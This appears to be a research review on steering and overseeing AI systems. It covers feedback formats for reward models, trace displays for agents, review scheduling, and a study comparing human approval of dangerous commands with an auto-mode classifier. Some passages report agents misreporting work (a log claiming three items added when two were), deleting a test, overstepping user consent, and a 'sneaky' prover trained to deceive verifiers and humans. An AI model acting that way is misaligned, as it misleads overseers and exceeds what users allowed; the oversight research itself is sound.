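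Two further tests with Qwen3-8B suggest that the benefit came from the written content. In the first, the researchers trained a proxy only on the expert's scores, using as many samples as in the largest written-feedback run. The language model over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps after every update, but took much longer to do so against proxies trained on full critiques. In the second, the proxy graded outputs with the expert's critique but not the score in its prompt, and then trained to produce the same grades without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the prompt contained both.

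However, the first test changed more than the feedback. The score-only proxy scored immediately, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so some of their robustness may have come from the reasoning and not from the expert's comments. A cleaner test would have compared two proxies that both reason before scoring, only one of which had learned from critiques.

Repeated feedback mattered as well as rich feedback. Ye and Benton retrained Qwen3-8B from the start against each of the fine-tuned proxies from successive cycles. The proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the start of training, but after several hundred steps, those from later cycles agreed more. Training against the proxies from the second and third cycles recovered the whole gap. Training against the first, which was fine-tuned only on critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. Feedback on early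 outputs therefore can't fully replace feedback on the unusual outputs that appear later.

To measure agreement, the researchers used the correlation between the two graders' advantages. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the outputs for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of an output roughly in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, so for a small step,

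change in expected expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is the size of the step. If the two graders' advantages are positively correlated, training on the proxy should raise the expert's score. The formula turned out to be too optimistic, and often predicted a rise while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suspect that faults such as incoherence or excessive length caused sudden collapses that the approximation misses. Estimating the correlation also took about 1,000 expert grades. As a result, the prompting methods spent most of their expert samples on measuring the proxy and very few on correcting it.

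In this experiment, sending the expert the outputs on which the proxy's grades varied most, or those on which the two graders disagreed most, worked no better than choosing outputs at random. The researchers tested this only with the prompting methods, which can use just five to ten critiques at a time, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from choosing better pairs for comparison.

The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about people. It covers two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. The expert's score also served as the measure of success, so a recovery of 100% means that the expert scored the outputs as highly as those from training in which it graded everything, not that the stories or plans were good. If Opus 4.1 overrates some kind of prose, richer feedback will also transmit that bias more faithfully.

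The savings are also measured in samples, not hours. The 20-fold saving for stories works out at about 7,500 critiques. A person who needs ten minutes for each would take 1,250 hours, and could have written scores alone in less time. The extra time hardly matters when a language model writes the critiques, but it could decide which format is better when human experts do.

### Critiques written by people

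Other researchers have used critiques by human annotators to train generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding final verdicts that match the human label. With only two possible verdicts, a model can be right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces any bad reasoning that came before a correct guess.

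In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of preferences with written explanations. They found that models often reached the correct verdict but gave a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging 44%. In one example, a model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but it did so because of the answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human annotator had rejected the second answer for its historical errors.

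They then gave a generative reward model extra reward if its verdict was right and its main arguments also matched the human critique. A wrong verdict earned no reward, even if the arguments matched. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, predicted human preferences more accurately when trained this way than when trained on verdicts alone, and their lead was stable after about 70 steps. Both versions reasoned before judging, so this comparison avoids the confound in Ye and Benton's score-only test. The result supports their conclusion that the content of the feedback helps, but the experiment measured how well a reward model predicts preferences and didn't test how well it resists over-optimisation.

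Another language model decided whether two critiques matched. Wang and colleagues checked this kind of judgement on only 49 examples. The best versions were right about 90% of the time, and the cheaper one they adopted was right 86% of the time. The method can also penalise a model for identifying a real fault that the annotator didn't mention.

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to stretch a small supply by training on 12,000 comparisons with critiques and 48,000 with only a label. An auxiliary model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of answers should cover. A second one marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. The reward model earns a bonus for a correct verdict that depends on these counts:

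bonus ∝ 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number missing and e the number wrong. With three correct, one missing and one wrong, the fraction is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point lowers the fraction more than a missing one, which discourages the reward model from padding its critiques with guesses.

The marked list also helps when all of the reward model's attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict. These attempts all earn the same reward, so the model has no differences in reward to learn from. The training procedure then uses the list to show the model which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. A single score couldn't be used this way because it doesn't identify what to fix.

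This method improved on the alternatives across seven benchmarks for reward models, using base models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. The alternatives included training on verdicts alone and the earlier method of Wang and colleagues, which reduces the match between critiques to a number. But all seven benchmarks test how well a reward model judges answers, not how well it trains a language model. A strong language model also turned the human critiques into lists of points, so the benefit isn't due to the human input alone.

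### Feedback formats at equal cost in time

A fair comparison of feedback formats would give the same people equal time with each, train a separate model on the feedback from each, and have other people judge the models. Very few studies come close to this.

In an early study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in a model's answers to questions. They trained a separate reward model on each type of error and scored parts of an answer as well as the whole. As a baseline, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question in pairs. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65.

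The language model trained on marked errors made fewer errors of each type than the one trained on comparisons. Annotators also found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Their overall preferences were more evenly split. On 200 test questions, they preferred the model trained on marked errors 61 times (30.5%) and the other model 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

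In this study, the reward model trained on comparisons predicted held-out preferences with only 57% accuracy, while the one for missing information predicted which answer was more complete with 71% accuracy. Wu and colleagues think the narrower question is less ambiguous. The separate reward models also let the developer adjust the result. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer by about a third but lowered the share of sentences that the factual reward model classified as correct from 86% to 76%.

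Another experiment in the same study tested whether it helps to show a model which parts of its text are the problem. The researchers trained GPT-2 to produce less toxic text, using the same automatic classifier for two kinds of feedback. With one score for the whole text, the toxicity measure fell from 0.192 to 0.130. With a score for how much each sentence changed the toxicity, it fell to 0.081. Since the classifier was the same, the additional improvement came from showing the model where the problem was.

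CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested a similar format with a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in two answers, ticked reasons for each, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone, because they spent most of the time reading a difficult question and two long answers. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

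People compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model trained on highlighted passages scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465, a difference that corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to winning between just over half and about 81% of comparisons. When the researchers cut the number of training pairs to match the other methods, the model trained on highlighted passages still scored 1620, so its advantage doesn't depend on having more pairs.

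The annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better and hardly at all on which exact passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differing highlights don't necessarily conflict, because each annotator marked a few faults out of many and might have accepted the others' choices. A more serious gap is that the researchers did not test a version in which Llama looked for faults and rewrote its answers without human help, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting rather than the highlights.

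*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared two feedback tools, with ten experts using each for 21 minutes. One was an ordinary pairwise tool, and the other let the experts explore and compare whole groups of behaviours. The group tool produced the better result in seven of the ten cases. Chance alone would produce seven or more about 17% of the time, and the researchers claim no statistical significance.

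All three studies found effects in the same direction, but none is large, and none used a frontier model. They make it plausible that marking faults is a good use of evaluators' time once they have read the answers. Free-written critiques take more effort than highlighting, and the studies don't test them with total effort held equal.

### Asking many small questions

People often can't write useful feedback because they don't know which details matter. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who have this problem when they want a website built. The system breaks a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of topics. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between or rank a few options, and the user can also answer that they don't know or don't care. It uses the answers to revise the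 remaining questions and then to write a requirements document from which a coding agent can build the site.

Each answer conveys little information, at most two bits, because it is a choice among four options. The system makes up for this by asking many questions and supplying most of the expertise itself. This is a way to improve steering without asking for longer comments, and it may suit people who could not have written them.

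The study reports a 54% relative improvement in alignment for non-experts over free-form chat with one of three models. "Alignment" here means the share of checklist items that the requirements document satisfies.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form chat | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

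With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the guided questions improved on free-form chat by 54%, but chat was an easy baseline because it did worse than asking the user nothing. The gain over the coding tool alone was 19%. Giving the document's five parts equal weight reduces the gain over chat to 31%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guided questions improved on chat by 9% and on the coding tool by less than 4%.

The non-experts in these results were also simulated. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played the user in 37 test cases, and another model scored the results. The simulated user's hidden wishes came from a requirements document based on a real website. In a separate check, DeepSeek-R1's answers matched the human annotators' agreed answers 68% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 72% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases. Scores rose as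 this person answered more questions, but the test included no comparison with chat, and the wishes came from a document rather than the person.

The answers can also serve as a training signal. The researchers trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user said it didn't care. This raised the average checklist score by roughly 0.01 in two test set-ups. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements, which a real user could not supply, raised it by about 0.03 to 0.04. On the three parts of the document left out of training, training on the user's replies alone slightly lowered the score in one set-up and slightly raised it in the other.

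Breaking a task down works only if a person can judge the pieces, and methods of this kind usually assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some pieces may remain matters of judgement, such as how much weight one experiment deserves in deciding whether a system is safe. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when a method carries answers forward, an early misunderstanding can shape every later question and lead the system to settle on the wrong goal.

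## Do richer outputs help people catch a system's mistakes?

People can only correct the mistakes they notice, so steering also depends on what a system shows them of its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. Most agents present their work as long text, and several research groups have built displays to replace or organise it. These displays help people find information in the record of an agent's work much faster, and find errors that are visible in the display itself. But in a controlled test with real runs of a web-browsing agent, a better display did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

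### The argument for visual output

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, made a widely quoted case for richer output in *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025). He described working with AI as a loop in which the model generates and the person verifies. Models generate quickly, so the person is the bottleneck. For example, if a model takes one minute to write a change and its user takes 20 minutes to check it, an instantaneous model would shorten the loop by 5%. Halving the checking time would shorten it by 48%. Karpathy wants to speed up checking with graphical interfaces because he finds looking at a visual display easier than reading text. His example is the display in code editors that marks added lines green and deleted lines red and lets the user accept or reject them with a keystroke.

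Karpathy took the idea further in a 2026 post, *On HTML as the current best default for LLM output*. He expects AI output to progress from raw text to formatted text, then to web pages with graphics and interactive parts, and eventually to interactive video generated directly by a neural network. He estimates that about a third of the brain is devoted to vision. For now, he recommends asking a model to structure its response as HTML, the language of web pages. *HTML as the New AI Output Format* (2026), a summary of the post, suggests using it for code reviews with annotated changes and for research reports. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a June 2026 remark in which Karpathy lists visualisers, dashboards and custom pages for research results among the things people can now simply ask for.

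Some people in AI safety have proposed displaying a model's internal state as well as its output. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. A display could colour each word according to the probe's estimate, turn the activations into images, or show hundreds of agents as a moving swarm. These displays are meant for supervision within seconds or minutes, when there is no time to read. A weaker but trusted AI could probably make most of these quick checks, so people would be needed mainly for rare, high-stakes decisions and in areas where the trusted AI is unreliable. The colours would also be only as accurate as the probe. ReasonDiag, a tool described in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), similarly depends on a detector. It lays out a model's reasoning steps along a line, highlights errors and shows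 how they spread to later steps.

All of these are arguments and designs, not findings. Their weak point is that being able to see an output easily doesn't mean being able to verify it. A person can take in a picture at a glance, but it shows only what someone, or some program, put in it. When the coding agent fixes the online shop's double charges, a colour-coded display makes the deleted test easy to spot. But it doesn't show that the agent never considered two customers paying at the same moment, because there is no code for that case to colour.

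### Finding information in a trace

Richer outputs most clearly help people look up what a system did. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool requests and results, and adds a timeline of the run. Eight people each studied two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard dashboard for the same agent, and answered questions about the agent's activity, use of time, output files, commands and technical problems. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. They also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

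The accuracy gap is partly due to a single score of 50% with the dashboard. Without it, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. More importantly, participants answered questions about what had happened in the trace, with guidance on where to look, and did not have to judge whether the agent's work was right.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, came closer to measuring error detection. Their system, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real coding sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with the agent's ordinary log. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log. Some questions asked where an error was or what had caused it. But the averages also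 include questions about what the agent did, and a question about an error's cause already reveals that there was an error.

The red marks also cover only failures that the software registers. In a separate study with eight expert users, one participant asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and write up the result as a web page. Red marks led him to three failures: a search tool had hit its usage limit, a command was too long, and the agent had called a tool it did not have. The last two happened because the agent had no permission to write files. The marks were useful for diagnosing these failures because each had produced an error message, but they would not reveal a mistake that produces no message, such as copying the wrong price from a website.

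VibeTrace also lets a user return to an earlier step, add a correction and continue from there, and it turns these corrections into written instructions for later tasks. Yan and colleagues tested the instructions on 20 programming problems that the system had not learned from, and the share solved rose from 65% to 68%, or less than one extra problem per run. An automatic checker took the user's place in this test and identified the failed attempts, so nobody had to notice a mistake.

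### Catching errors when the evidence is on the screen

A better layout can help people catch errors if everything they need for the check is in front of them. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 125 people to see solutions to grade-school maths problems in one of four formats. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. Each person reviewed ten solutions, judged whether each was correct, and identified the faulty step if it was not.

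| Format | Error detection rate | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | about 60 s |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The study's conditions favoured the displays. The solutions had only four to seven steps, the problem stayed visible beside them, and each quantity kept the same colour throughout. In one problem, which asks for the area of a bathroom ten six-inch tiles wide and twenty long, a reader can catch a wrong conversion from inches to feet just by following the steps. Participants also had good reason to suspect errors, since 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained one. All three new formats added a summary of the key numbers, so some of the benefit may have come from the summary rather than the visual layout.

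### Checking an agent's work on the web

An agent that searches the web is harder to check, because the evidence may be on a page it never opened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for its user and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

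In the first study, people used the existing interface. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

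The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A text with citations justified the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and listed the assumptions it had made. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each format.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
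|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The flowchart probably did worst because it drew attention to the order of the steps, while many errors occurred within a step. An agent can open the right page and still read the wrong figure. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. Looking at the process did help when a whole step was missing. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the task required it to check.

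The list of requirements and assumptions was organized around the task instead of the steps the agent took. It directed people to what had to be true and separated those requirements from what the agent had only assumed, such as that the buyer of a museum membership did not want to bring guests. It also showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant complained that the other two formats conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

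The ranking is tentative because the formats were used with different tasks and the percentages for wrong answers are based on about 23 judgements each. The list's lead over the flowchart was 15 correct judgements to 9. People also spent about a third longer with the list and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The extra checking may explain part of the list's advantage.

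### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list. Each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant part of the trace, with highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the existing one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values and corrects for small samples:

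g = (mean_new − mean_old) / s × (1 − 3 / (4·df − 1))

Here s is the pooled standard deviation and df is the number of degrees of freedom. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by an s of about 62 and multiplying by a correction of 0.97 gives a g of −0.65. Across all answers, the new interface saved only 12 seconds, a g of −0.29.

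Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a g of 0.18. Even this small rise did not come from catching more errors. The published percentages and averages are enough to work out the number of judgements of each kind:

| | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
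| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The whole improvement came from two right answers that people had rejected with the old interface. Accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of oversight. If an agent were right nine times in ten and people judged its answers at these rates, their overall accuracy would rise from 88% to 95% without their catching any more errors.

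The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so lower confidence was a sign that the answer might be wrong. With the new interface, they were about equally confident either way. Their confidence when accepting wrong answers increased, with an effect size of g = 0.85.

With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time saved in rejecting wrong answers, and from 0.01 to 1.88 for the added confidence in accepted wrong ones. The study can't rule out a real improvement in error detection. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. People with less time or motivation might depend more on the display, which could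 help or hurt their ability to catch mistakes.

One likely reason for the false confidence is that the new interface repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. The links led to evidence that the agent had selected. Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, but they had no comparable way to check whether the agent had overlooked a better source. The reasoning text in a trace is also an imperfect guide to an agent's behaviour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reduced monitorability, meaning that its reasoning was a less useful guide to its behaviour.

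Listing assumptions also lets people steer the agent towards what they want even when it has made no factual mistake. Scoring answers as right or wrong does not measure this benefit. In the first study, no single answer suited every family. Three participants noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation: the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also tended to assume that the family lived in Washington state when pricing a children's museum, but not when pricing the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box.

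### Why visible evidence can be unhelpful

Research on earlier AI systems found similar problems. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people judge when to rely on a machine, and so reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite extensive work in which explanations often failed to improve people's understanding, decisions or choice of when to rely on the system. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

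An explanation helps people catch errors only if they use it to check the answer, which takes effort. If they don't, they may trust the answer more just because it comes with an explanation. In the study of the three summaries, one participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

Bayes' rule shows when such evidence should count:

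odds that the work is right, after seeing E = odds before × P(E if right) / P(E if wrong)

A clear picture of a system's process can be almost useless as a check if it would look much the same when the work was wrong. As an invented example, suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones come with a sensible-looking process, seeing one raises the probability that the answer is right only to 51%. If a targeted test passes for 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a pass raises the probability to 90%.

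This also explains why the studies of displays seem to disagree. A display can make people faster just by putting information where they can find it, and it can improve their comprehension by showing how the steps fit together. AgentGUI and VibeTrace do both. But people can detect errors only if the display contains something that distinguishes wrong work from right work, and their trust can be well calibrated only if the display also shows where that evidence is missing. The maths diagrams contained the evidence people needed to find the errors, but the web agent's trace often didn't, and the green ticks made missing evidence harder to notice.

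In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed what people do when nothing on the screen signals an error. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

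Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Without such a signal, they often ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, so a passing result was clear and quick to read but gave almost no evidence of whether the code was correct. Some participants also misread evidence that did expose the defect.

People who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, but they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is compatible with careful reading and thought. Programming skill seemed to matter too. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience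 with AI agents made no detectable difference. So even when a display points to the right place, people still need enough knowledge to recognise what is wrong.

Visible failures may also briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect fades so quickly.

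### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on grade-school maths. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and with wrong ones when its role was "sneaky". They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. The sneaky solutions trained the verifier to detect real errors instead of relying on style.

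No person took part in the training, but as it progressed, human evaluators working under time limits became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Training a model only to reach correct answers could instead make its solutions harder to check. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained purely for correctness.

Evaluators became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same pressure to convince a verifier can also produce errors that are harder for people to detect. The researchers kept the two roles apart by using problems with known answers and rewarding the helpful prover only when it was right. Much of the work that people most need to oversee has no known answers, so a developer who rewards convincing explanations can't be sure whether she is training a helpful prover or a sneaky one.

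## Does faster or more frequent checking give people more control?

Checking an agent's work early and often should give people more control, because a mistake is easiest to fix before other work depends on it. But a check only helps if the person notices the mistake, and people who approve one routine action after another notice very little. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. Ye and Benton's work with successive proxies showed that fresh feedback matters during training too, but when people supervise a running agent, each check also leaves them less attention for later ones.

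### The arithmetic of early correction

Suppose an agent works through a task in 20 steps and has a 2% chance of making an error at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it finishes with no errors is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If a person checks the work after step 10 and repairs 80% of the errors, each of the first ten steps has only a 0.4% chance of leaving an unrepaired error, and the chance of finishing with none rises to 0.996¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or 78%. If the check catches only 13.6% of errors, which is how often the testers caught the dangerous command, the chance is 69%, barely better than with no check.

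More frequent checks don't easily make up for poor ones. If a person checks all twenty steps as they happen but catches only 13.6% of errors, 71% of runs end without errors. That is a worse result than one careful check halfway through produces.

This calculation leaves out the main reason to check early, which is that later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop decides at step 3 that the double charges come from the wrong component. A check after step 5 wastes three steps of work, while a check after step 20 wastes 18. By the calculation above, a single check that catches 80% of errors would do the most good after step 20, when it covers the whole run and leaves 92% of runs clean. But a reviewer who faces 20 steps at once will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. If she caught only 40%, the final check would do only about as well as a halfway check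 that catches 80%, even if repairs took no work.

### Where to put a limited number of reviews

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) works out when a person should review an agent's work if she can do so only a few times. In the model, the agent produces something in T stages and the person reviews it K times. She knows what she wants from each stage, but the agent has only her initial description and her feedback so far.

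Two assumptions drive the result. The agent's expected squared error at a stage grows with the number of stages since the last review and depends on nothing else. A review also costs more the later it comes, because the person has to read everything produced so far. In return, it cuts the error in the stages since the previous review to a fixed fraction κ of what it would have been. In the simplest version, the error grows by the same amount at each stage and the cost of a review is proportional to the length of the draft. The best schedule then minimises

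κ × Σ dⱼ(dⱼ + 1)/2 + d_K(d_K + 1)/2 + η × Σ sₖ

Here the reviews take place after stages s₁ to s_K, and η is the effort of reading one stage relative to the growth in error per stage. The gaps d₀ to d_(K−1) are the numbers of stages leading up to each review, and d_K is the number of stages after the last one.

The first term favours even gaps, because error grows more than proportionally with the length of a gap. Two gaps of three stages contribute 6 + 6 = 12 before multiplying by κ, while gaps of one and five contribute 1 + 15 = 16. If reading took no effort, the gaps before reviews should therefore differ by at most one stage. Because reading does take effort, the reviews should come earlier. Adding a stage before the first review gives the person one more stage to read at every review, whereas adding one just before the last review adds reading only to that review.

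Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule, the gaps between reviews stay the same or grow as the work proceeds. With ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4, the reviews should come after stages 1, 4 and 9. With the same κ and no reading cost, they could come after stages 3, 6 and 10. If the reading cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start, leaving the rest of the work unreviewed.

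In this model, early reviews are better only because short drafts are quicker to read. The model leaves out the usual reasons for correcting early, which are that early feedback may be more informative and that a mistake at one stage may spoil the next. If the person read only what had changed since her last review, evenly spaced reviews would be best again. The model also holds κ constant, so she reviews as carefully the tenth time as the first.

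Luo and Ding tested six review schedules on two tasks with ten stages each. An agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers in one task and built ten web pages in the other. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge, which scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality (tokens read) | Web pages: quality (sum of stage numbers) |
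|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 (0) | 4.36 (0) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 (511) | 6.21 (6) |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 (819) | 7.74 (10) |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 (1,122) | 7.04 (14) |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 (1,180) | 7.56 (15) |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 (1,797) | 6.58 (24) |

Three reviews at any point were much better than none. For the related-work sections, the timing of the reviews made no clear difference to quality. The five average scores were within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.18. The only benefit of reviewing these sections early was that there was less to read, because early drafts are shorter. Timing mattered more for the web pages, where doing all the reviews at the start or all at the end gave worse results than spreading them out.

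The experiments hardly test the theorem, however. Four of the five schedules have gaps that never shrink, including the nearly even one, whose gaps are 2, 3 and 3. Only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 has shrinking gaps. The results suggest that leaving every review until late is wasteful, but they can't show that widening gaps are better than even ones. They also can't show what happens when the reviewer gets tired, since no person took part.

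### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, the alternative Anthropic built, a language-model classifier decides whether each potentially risky action may go ahead.

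In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode's classifier judged the same 1,053 commands.

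The testers stopped 143 of them (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not report whether it varied the number of earlier prompts at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster from the start, in which case the decline would overstate the effect of fatigue.

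With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. It is less certain that the figure applies to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database is at risk may look more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, so it should have been easier to catch than many real mistakes.

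The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Anthropic had reported in March that the version then in use blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so the set can't be used to compare the classifier with people.

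In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. It therefore depends on how clearly the user has said what she wants. It can take over blocking destructive commands, but it can't independently check whether the agent is building the right thing.

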